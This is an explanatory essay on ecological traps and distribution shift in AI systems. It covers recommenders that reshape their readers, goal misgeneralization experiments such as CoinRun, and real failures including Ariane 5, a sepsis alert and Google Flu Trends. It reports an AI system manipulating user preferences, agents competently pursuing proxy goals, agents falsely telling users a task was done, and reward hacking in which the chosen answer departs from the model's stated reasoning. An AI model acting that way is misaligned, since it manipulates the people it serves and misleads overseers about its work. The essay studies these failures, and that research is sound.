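A news recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its readers, or by changing them so that their clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs *auto-induced distributional shift*. They say that an algorithm has an incentive to cause such a shift if the shift would improve its score. The algorithm may not act on that incentive, because its training method may never reward behavior that improves the score only later.

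They tested this with a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now but adds a whole point to the next round. The researchers set the program to maximize only its current round's score, so it should never cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Programs that had recently cooperated were collecting the extra points, so the method tended to copy them, and large populations often learned to cooperate even though the researchers hadn't changed the reward.

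Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where showing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers came back more often if the top article interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but its audience also changed faster and readers' interests shifted further. This shows that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. The researchers built the effects on readers into the simulation, so it doesn't show how strong they are on real sites.

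They tried to prevent this by regularly moving each program to a different copy of the environment, so that another program would benefit from any change it had made. The swapping mostly worked in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

These effects are harder to study in chatbots because chatbot users can adapt in more ways than news readers can. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats the user and the language model as a single system in which each responds to the other. People learn to write better prompts, for instance, and rely on a model less after they see it make mistakes. A test on a fixed set of prompts leaves out these changes.

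### Preferences that an AI influences

If a system can change what people want, their satisfaction is no longer reliable evidence that it serves them well. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If an AI system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

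A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but shorter planning isn't a general solution. Clickbait gets an immediate click but later makes readers lose trust in the site, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Another option is to judge everything by a person's original preferences. That protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already likes them when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind later.

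Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences should count and find problems with all of them. Some allow influence that people would object to, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. One of the cautious rules permits a policy only if every version of the person, influenced or not, would like it at least as much as having no system. In Bob's case, the rule permits only doing nothing. The rule would also exclude much useful influence, such as a tutor getting a reluctant student interested in mathematics.

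*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that interacting with language models temporarily shifted people's values toward a more personal focus. It also cites an experiment in which people chatted for five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their moral judgments. The effects lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. This avoids deciding which preferences are correct, but someone still has to choose the baseline. The baseline is hard to identify for a teenager who has used chatbots since childhood.

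### Who causes the change

In both the meadow and the hospitals, good results can remove something that later results depend on. Because the butterflies did well on plantain, they lost their preference for *Collinsia*. Successful treatment can erase the evidence that patients need it. The two cases differ mainly in what causes the harmful change. The cattle would have left Schneider's Meadow whatever the butterflies ate, whereas a performative model helps produce the data that lead to its errors.

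Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomly choosing some hospitals to use a model and others to go without it, then comparing how patients do. Such a trial can reveal harm that the model causes, but a similar comparison at Schneider's Meadow before 2005 would only have confirmed that plantain was the better plant. To see the danger, someone had to ask what would happen if the cattle left, as the researchers did in 1993.

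An AI system can create this second problem without influencing its inputs. Suppose a company's mail filter catches false invoices so well that the company lays off the employees who used to check invoices by phoning suppliers. The filter's accuracy stays the same, and a trial comparing companies with and without it would show that it saves money. But if thieves later find a way past the filter, the company will have nobody left to check the invoices by phone.

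## Experiments in which AI agents pursue the wrong goal competently

Researchers can train an artificial agent in one environment, freeze its weights, change a single feature of the environment and watch what it does. This is close to rerunning the history of Schneider's Meadow with the cattle still in it, which nobody can do.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this kind used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. It earned points only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally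 ran past the coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain goal misgeneralization.

The agent sometimes got the coin anyway because it was in the agent's path. To measure how often this happened by accident, the researchers made the coin invisible. The agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible, so any attraction to the coin was weak.

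When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level also went for coins elsewhere.

It is less clear what the original agent was running toward. "Move right" and "reach the wall at the end" lead to the same behavior in a normal level, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, which fits "move right". But the training method also produces a *critic*, a part of the system that estimates how much reward lies ahead and helps train the part that acts. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall, and they barely depended on whether a coin was there. The two parts had learned different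 substitutes for the coin, so speaking of "the agent's goal" is a simplification.

In another of their experiments, an agent in a maze collected keys to open chests. Each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so only half of the keys could be used. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it even spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

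### Shields, guides and needless questions

Shah and colleagues found a similar excess in a game where an agent collects apples while monsters chase it. The agent can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters that run into the agent. They trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

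The agent that followed a bad guide to the colored spheres is more telling in one respect, because another team had built it to learn from others and nobody had designed its training to produce a failure. In training, the guide always visited the spheres in the right order but sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. The agent didn't need to use its own score to check whether the guide was right.

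Shah and colleagues also produced a failure of this type in a language model without training it further. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns. In each example, a computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the problem was 6 + 2, it began with a question, as the computer had in every example. It asked "What's 6?", even though its instructions were to give the answer once it knew all the values.

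### Why training cannot choose between the goals

Two goals that lead to the same actions in every training level also lead to the same score, so the score gives no reason to prefer either. Rewarding the agent for getting the coin doesn't help, because in training an agent that runs to the end of the level gets the coin as often as one that looks for it.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that learns to book flights from the choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, because she dislikes paying more, stopping and flying at night. The assistant learns +1, −5 and +2. The first three rows below show one of Alice's past choices, and the last two show a new choice I added to illustrate the difference.

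| Flight | Price | Stops | At night | Total with Alice's weights | Total with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New: cheap day flight | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank Alice's past choice first, because both strongly penalize stops and only that flight was nonstop. When two flights are nonstop, the two sets rank different flights first, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

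When the training data fit more than one goal, the goal an agent learns depends on what the learning method picks up most easily, and on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version and traced the preference to agents detecting the object through one arbitrary color channel. Repeating the training with a different random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, could change an agent's preference.

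*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves in general that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that as a prediction problem, using agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 new environments.

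### Rare levels and worst-case regret

Moving a few coins during training works, but somebody has to think of it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a training method could find the informative levels by itself.

One of their examples is a mouse in a maze that should go to a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal. A level *distinguishes* the two goals if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall more than a set amount short of the best possible reward. Levels with the cheese in the corner don't distinguish them, but most levels with the cheese elsewhere do. The researchers consider a shift in which distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels.

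Standard training maximizes the average reward over the training levels. Suppose that a mouse earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and that the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels (α = 1%). A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages 0.99 in training, while a perfect mouse averages 1. Training never reaches perfection, so it may well stop at 0.99. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of deployment levels (β = 90%), the same mouse averages 0.1 there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that standard training allows this kind of failure whenever α is no larger than the shortfall from the maximum average reward at which training may stop.

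*Regret* is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and what the agent gets. If V(π, θ) is the average reward of rule π in level θ, its regret there is

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where the maximum is over all possible rules π′. *Minimax regret* training looks for the rule whose regret is smallest on the worst possible mix of levels. The mouse that goes to the corner has an average regret of only 0.01 in training. But an adversary that can choose the levels will pick only those with the cheese elsewhere, where its regret is 1. The mouse can reduce that only by learning to look for the cheese. The researchers prove that if training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, whatever β is.

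Guarding against the lowest reward would not work as well. If a wall surrounds the cheese, every mouse gets a reward of 0, so an adversary looking for low rewards could keep choosing such mazes, from which the mouse learns nothing. An adversary looking for high regret would have no reason to choose them, because the regret is zero when no mouse could do better.

For the proof to apply, developers must be able to create levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the intended one, and reward the right behavior in them. This is much easier in a maze than in an office. Developers don't need to know what the proxy goal is or which levels distinguish it.

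The researchers tested this in three simulated mazes, with α ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Standard training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in the corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the threshold was about 1%. The regret-based methods keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. In the corner maze, all of them worked at 1%. The most advanced one also made edited copies of its levels and calculated the best possible reward exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every α tested above zero.

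The other versions failed when distinguishing levels were very rare, partly because a method can't repeat a level that has never come up. Regret was also hard to estimate because developers usually can't calculate the best possible reward. The more practical versions instead used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. In the maze with many keys and few chests, the agent rarely did well by chance, so its estimated regret could be far too low. The method that edited levels did worse there than standard training when it relied on these estimates.

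### Language models in changed surroundings

Recent experiments with language models mostly change the tools or software that the models use. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on simple calendar, task and mail services. Each service had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest. Some agents first completed a task correctly on one version, then got a similar task on either the same version or the other one. Others got only the second task. The services accepted outdated requests without reporting an error.

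When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time, partly because their default guesses often happened to be right. Agents whose experience was still valid always succeeded, while those whose experience was out of date succeeded only 23% of the time.

Many agents repeated the old request even when the change was visible. In one case, the calendar had renamed its participants field from "attendees" to "guests". The agent's current description of the tool listed "guests", but the agent wrote "attendees", and the calendar saved an event without participants. With visible changes like this, agents with outdated experience succeeded 49% of the time. In 347 of the 348 failures with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

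More outdated experience made the problem worse, with success falling from 46% after one earlier task to 26% after ten. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of how language-model agents drift from their assigned goals, similarly found evidence that agents become more prone to copying patterns as their context grows.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They took tasks that a model had solved and changed something its solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder, while keeping the task solvable. Across seven models, the average success rate on one set of tasks fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. For GPT-5.5, the best of the seven on the original tasks, it fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. These figures don't measure how often ordinary software updates cause failures, because the researchers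 kept only changes that broke the original solution.

Singh and colleagues also tried changing the environment in some of the training tasks, much like moving the coin in some training levels. Ordinary further training of a small model raised its success on tasks with unchanged environments from 36.3% to 56.9%, but on tasks with changed environments only from 7.1% to 11.1%. When half of the training tasks had changed environments, success on changed tasks rose to 27.6%, with almost no loss on unchanged ones.

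Other tests have found similar persistence. *STT-Arena* (2026) describes models that kept retrying a blocked route without checking what had changed. In 36.3% of the relevant cases in *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents gave the same description of how their environment worked before and after it changed. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) silently changed which of several interchangeable groups of tools was reliable. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns. Less capable models often left out the reliable group, while the most advanced ones kept using it alongside the others.

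### Wrong goal or lack of competence?

A lack of competence, rather than a wrong goal, could explain why all these agents failed. The CoinRun agent had never encountered a coin in the middle of a level, so perhaps it didn't recognize one there. Several kinds of evidence help to distinguish the two explanations.

One test of whether an agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal is whether it does well by the standard of that goal. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal and if it were only reacting to whatever was in front of it. On artificial paths in a simple grid, those that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, while those that mostly wandered at random had a probability of about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in more complex environments. Abdel Sadek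 and colleagues used a simpler check and found that their failing agents still earned high rewards on the proxy goal, so they could clearly find their way around a maze.

This doesn't show that the agent could have achieved the intended goal, which Shah and colleagues' definition also requires. Researchers can test this in a language model by telling it what has changed. When Singh and colleagues did so, the models regained an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to work out what had changed, and the rest from being unable to deal with the change even when told about it.

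But this result is also evidence against a wrong goal. Once the models had the information, they did what the user wanted, like the doctor who switches drugs after hearing about the resistance. The same is true of most of the agents in Xu and colleagues' experiment. Among agents with complete documentation, success rose from 46% to 99% when the request came with an instruction to read it. Agents that checked the saved result after an outdated request corrected the error in 94 of 97 cases. These agents had outdated habits rather than wrong goals. The habits were hard to change, though, since a notice that the service had been updated raised success only to 50%.

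Evidence of a wrong goal is stronger when an agent has the relevant information and still acts against the intended goal, as the agent with the bad guide did. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer parallel to CoinRun in language models. During training, the position of the rewarded answer was confounded with its correctness. Models then sometimes wrote reasoning that supported the correct answer but chose the letter that training had rewarded. They evidently could work out the correct answer, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it chooses.

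The distinction matters because greater competence can make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that understands its environment better will make fewer incompetent mistakes but will also plan more effectively toward a wrong goal. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning raised one model's success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9%, as one would expect if its goal was sound, but more reasoning did not consistently help every model.

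### Which experiments resemble a trap

Most of these experiments match an evolutionary trap, because the agent's weights stayed fixed while its environment changed.

| Experiment | What changed | The agent's weights |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Researchers moved the coin | Frozen |
| Keys and chests | Keys became more common than chests | Frozen |
| Apples and shields | The agent destroyed the monsters | Frozen |
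| Colored spheres | A bad guide replaced a good one | Frozen |
| Calendar, task and mail services | A tool changed without notice | Frozen, but the agent had a memory |
| Tree harvesting | The agent cut down the trees | Still changing |

CoinRun is a particularly clear match for an ecological trap because the agent could have taken the better option of reaching the coin. In the game with shields, the agent's own success made its habit useless, much as a model can change the data it later has to predict.

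The failure of agents with a memory counts as an ecological trap if we treat their records of earlier tasks as part of what they observe. But new agents with the same weights mostly avoided the failure, so the trap depended on the agent's experience as well as its training. An animal that looks for habitat like its birthplace can be trapped in the same way.

The tree-harvesting agent fits less well because it never stopped learning. Shah and colleagues put it in a small world with up to ten trees and gave it a point for each one it cut down. New trees appeared more slowly when fewer were left. By their formula, the chance of a new tree was about 29% with nine trees standing, 9% with one, and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so clumsy that cutting trees faster always raised its score. It kept improving until it had cut down every tree in most copies of its world, and then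 scored almost no points for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave trees standing when few remained.

Continued learning can also prevent a failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent that kept learning in the test levels correctly went for the coin, even though it received no reward information there. The tree-harvesting agent learned only after the damage, and it recovered because new trees could still appear. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth from an empty world to zero, the agent cut down all the trees and never recovered.

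## Automated systems that failed when their surroundings changed

In an experiment, researchers decide what changes and can check that everything else stays the same. In a real failure, several things often change at once, and nobody may have measured how well the system worked before. To see how closely a real failure resembles a trap, we can ask whether the system used to work well, whether the system itself stayed the same, and whether a better option was available.

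### A rocket with another rocket's software

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about half a minute after liftoff on June 4, 1996. Engineers had reused a software rule that worked on a different rocket. This is a limiting case because none of the Ariane 5's software was trained on data.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to two guidance units, one active and one a backup, which measured the rocket's tilt and motion. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. One part of it worked out the unit's orientation before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff, when its results no longer meant anything. On earlier Arianes, running it after liftoff let the launch team restart a countdown halted in its last seconds without repeating a procedure that took at least 45 minutes. They used this feature once, in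 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

This part of the software calculated a number that depended on the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number stayed safely below the limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after liftoff the number became too large. The software then reported a fault and shut the unit down, as it was designed to do for any such error. The backup unit had done the same a twentieth of a second earlier. Shutting down makes sense when a component breaks at random, because the other unit can take over, but it doesn't help when both units have the same flaw and are on the same flight.

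The rocket's main computer then acted more like a hatchling crawling toward a lamp. It had steered correctly while its signals came from a working unit, but the failed unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. It swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a tilt that had not occurred, and the air tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to limit the computer's workload and because they believed the values could not get too large. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against flight-path data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the units' requirements. In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with a software imitation, partly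 because they considered the real ones fully tested. When investigators later ran the real software with the actual flight path, it failed in the same way.

The project already had the new flight path, so preventing this failure did not require anyone to imagine an unfamiliar environment. The software had worked before and had not changed, and a better option existed because the guidance units could have kept sending their best estimates. But the guidance units stopped working, which is a loss of competence, and only the main computer competently did the wrong thing.

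### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that calculates patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and can alert staff when it is high. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch the model off in April 2020. It was giving false alerts because COVID-19 had changed the mix of patients, and with it the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Patients with a fever but no bacterial sepsis were like the bad sites that acquired the cue in the worked example.

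The model itself had not changed. Its first version, the only one available at the time, gave fixed weights to the facts in a patient's record, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared sepsis alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived. Three weeks after their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before them, but 43% more alerts a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Part of this rise was to be expected, because hospitals had canceled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%.

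The researchers didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many may have correctly identified patients in danger, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. The alerts were still a problem because staff were already stretched and hospitals had designed their response to the alerts around bacterial sepsis. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

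The model may never have worked well, in which case it is not a good example of a trap. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 38,455 stays at the same hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It set off alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. By these figures, about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

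Epic had reported much better results. *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an announcement from the university, attributes the difference to how sepsis was defined. Epic identified cases from billing codes alone, which the Michigan researchers consider imprecise. So whether the model worked well before the pandemic depends partly on what people wanted it to predict.

The model was already weak before the pandemic made it visibly worse, so the hospital could not assume that the alerts would be safe to turn back on once the pandemic ended. Epic released a new version in 2022 that trains on each hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the new version ranked patients much better, but that most hospitals would still get many false alarms.

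### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain search terms to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the same figure from doctors' reports, but about two weeks late. Google's rule relied on people searching for these terms more often when more of them were ill.

Google's engineers chose the search terms for Google Flu Trends by testing 50 million candidates and keeping those that best matched only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance or because they are popular in winter. The engineers removed some obvious cases, such as searches about high school basketball, but the first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Finlayson and colleagues list that pandemic as an example of how new diseases harm predictive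 models.

Google updated the model in 2009 and then left it almost unchanged until October 2013. Between August 2011 and September 2013, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 flu season, and at one point in the next season they were more than double the CDC's figure.

Google's changes to its own search service are a more likely cause of the model's errors than alarming news stories, which are often said to have led healthy people to search for flu. News stories may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but they can't explain two years of errors, and the updated model had coped with earlier scares. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase searches about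 flu even if no more people caught it. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. This evidence is indirect, because Google never published the full list of terms that the model used.

Another part of the same company caused this change while improving a different product. This differs from the case of a performative model, whose own predictions cause the change. Google had the information it needed to anticipate the problem, just as the Ariane project knew the new flight path.

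A simple forecast based on the CDC's older reports and the time of year was more accurate than Google Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.31 percentage points compared with 0.49. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches still contained useful information. But a simple forecast had already been almost as accurate as Google's model in 2010, which makes the model's earlier success less impressive. Google revised the model in October 2013, but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* reported that it still had problems the following winter. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

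### A risk score tracked for five years

The best before-and-after comparison comes from the health system run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Its risk score ranks more than five million patients by how likely they are to be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and staff use the ranking to decide who needs extra care. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores for every December from 2016 to 2020 with the original formula, so the rule stayed the same throughout.

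Of the patients flagged in 2016 (the tenth with the highest scores), 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days. That share hardly changed for two years, then fell to 15.7% for patients flagged in 2019 and 14.3% for 2020. In 2020, the score flagged about 18,000 more patients unnecessarily than in 2016.

Most of this decline came from a drop in hospitalizations and deaths, not from the score becoming worse at finding patients at risk. The share of all patients who were hospitalized or died fell 21%, from 3.76% to 2.97%, while the share of flags that were correct fell 22%. The score caught about 48% of the bad outcomes in both years. Because it always flags a tenth of patients, more of its flags are wrong when fewer patients are hospitalized or die.

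Some of those patients may have needed a hospital but stayed away because of the pandemic. If so, the score was right that they were at risk, but the records count these predictions as mistakes. But the pandemic may not explain the whole decline. The largest one-year fall was for patients flagged in December 2019, whose outcomes the researchers measured in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to affect American hospitals.

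The department also tracks the share of high-risk patients who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020, and would not have revealed a problem on its own. But among the flagged patients who received palliative care, the share who neither died nor were hospitalized within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%.

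This case passes the first two tests more clearly than the sepsis alert does. The better option is harder to identify. Flagging fewer patients would have avoided some unnecessary flags but also missed more patients who needed help.

### Old websites and old facts

Language models that use websites on people's behalf face a similar problem whenever a site is redesigned. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modeled on different periods of the web. The tasks and information were the same in every version. They then trained small language models to imitate a more capable agent on some versions. The table gives the success rates of one of these models, Qwen-3 4B.

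| Versions used in training | Success on version 1 (oldest) | Success on version 5 | Success on version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on the oldest version raised success there by one percentage point and roughly halved it on version 5. The untrained model did almost as well on version 5 as on the oldest version, so the newer site was not much harder. People completed about 97% of the tasks on every version. An agent trained on several versions also did well on version 6, which it had never encountered. Similarly, moving the coin in some training levels helped the CoinRun agent.

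Training on one old version was not always harmful. Another model, Llama-3.1 8B, completed almost no tasks before training. After training on version 1, it completed 18.1% of tasks on that version and 7.1% on version 5, so its new skills carried over, but poorly. Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, which may adapt more easily.

Facts can go out of date too. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), journalists from 22 public broadcasters questioned AI assistants about the news in late May and early June 2025. The Standard's *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each identified Francis as Pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had already succeeded him.

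The same answer would have been correct a few weeks earlier, and newspapers had widely reported the right one. But companies often update their assistants, so outsiders can't tell whether these assistants had stayed the same. The study also doesn't show how common such errors were. The EBU (2025) found major inaccuracies in 20% of answers, but that figure includes invented details as well as outdated facts.

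### Robotaxis in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power outage in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The outage affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that the requests backed up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

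Asking for help is a sensible rule when few cars need it. Suppose Waymo's staff can answer ten requests a minute. If five cars a minute ask, each gets an answer almost immediately. If 15 ask, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting in the street. Each car is following the same rule as before at the same kind of unlit traffic light, but the rule now works badly because so many cars are following it at once. The two guidance units on Ariane 5 failed together for a related reason. Stanford CIS, a center that studies technology and law, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

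Waymo ended the problem by having its cars park and then returning them to their depots in waves. It also planned a software update to make them cross dark intersections more decisively (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). A better option was therefore probably available, although a car that requests help less often may also make more mistakes. Most of what is known about the rule and its earlier performance comes from Waymo.

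### Which cases pass

| Case | Did it work well before? | Did it stay the same? | Was there a better option? | When did people notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Yes, on Ariane 4 | Almost exactly | Yes | Within seconds |
| Sepsis alert | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, turning it off | After a few weeks |
| Google Flu Trends | Partly | Mostly, from 2009 to 2013 | Yes, using CDC data | After about 18 months |
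| Veterans' risk score | Yes | Yes | Unclear | In a later study |
| Agent trained on an old website | Slightly better than without training | Yes | Yes | In the experiment |
| Assistants naming the wrong Pope | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Within weeks |
| Robotaxis | Apparently | Yes | Probably | Within hours |

The robotaxis are the closest real-world match to an ecological trap, if Waymo's account is right. Ariane 5 also passes all three tests, but its failure was mostly a breakdown rather than a bad choice. The website agent passes too, though only in an experiment, and it had very little advantage to lose.

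People quickly noticed the failures when a rocket exploded or cars blocked the street, but the errors of Google Flu Trends and the veterans' risk score came to light only because someone kept independent records of what had happened. If the CDC had stopped collecting doctors' reports in 2010 because Google's estimates seemed good enough, it would have had nothing to check the estimates against, and they would have continued to look accurate.

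## What theory says about acting well in a changing environment

A theorem about learning explains why Google needed the CDC's records, not just more searches, to tell that its flu estimates were too high. Other results from machine learning and biology describe what an agent needs to keep doing well when its environment changes.

### What old data can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask when a rule learned in one environment will work in another. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's mail and now has to serve a new user. Let ε_old(*h*) be the share of cases that a rule *h* gets wrong in the old environment, and ε_new(*h*) the share it gets wrong in the new one. They prove that

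ε_new(*h*) ≤ ε_old(*h*) + *D* + λ.

*D* measures how far the inputs differ. Take any two rules that the learner could have chosen, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the two environments. *D* is the largest gap that any pair of rules produces. λ is the error of the best single rule for both environments, meaning the rule whose two error rates have the smallest sum, and λ is that sum. (A further term allows for estimating *D* from a limited sample.)

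The proof compares *h* with the best single rule, *h**. In the new environment, *h* can be wrong only where *h** is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree at most *D* more often in the new environment than in the old one, and in the old one they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding *D* to these error rates gives the bound.

Suppose a bird judges patches of forest by leaf color alone. Half of the patches are green and have insects, and the other half are brown and have none. The rule "green is good" is then always right. The table shows two ways the forest might change.

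| Change | Old error | *D* | λ | Bound on new error | Actual new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying kills the insects in 80% of green patches | 0 | 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Green patches fall from 50% to 10% of the forest | 0 | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |

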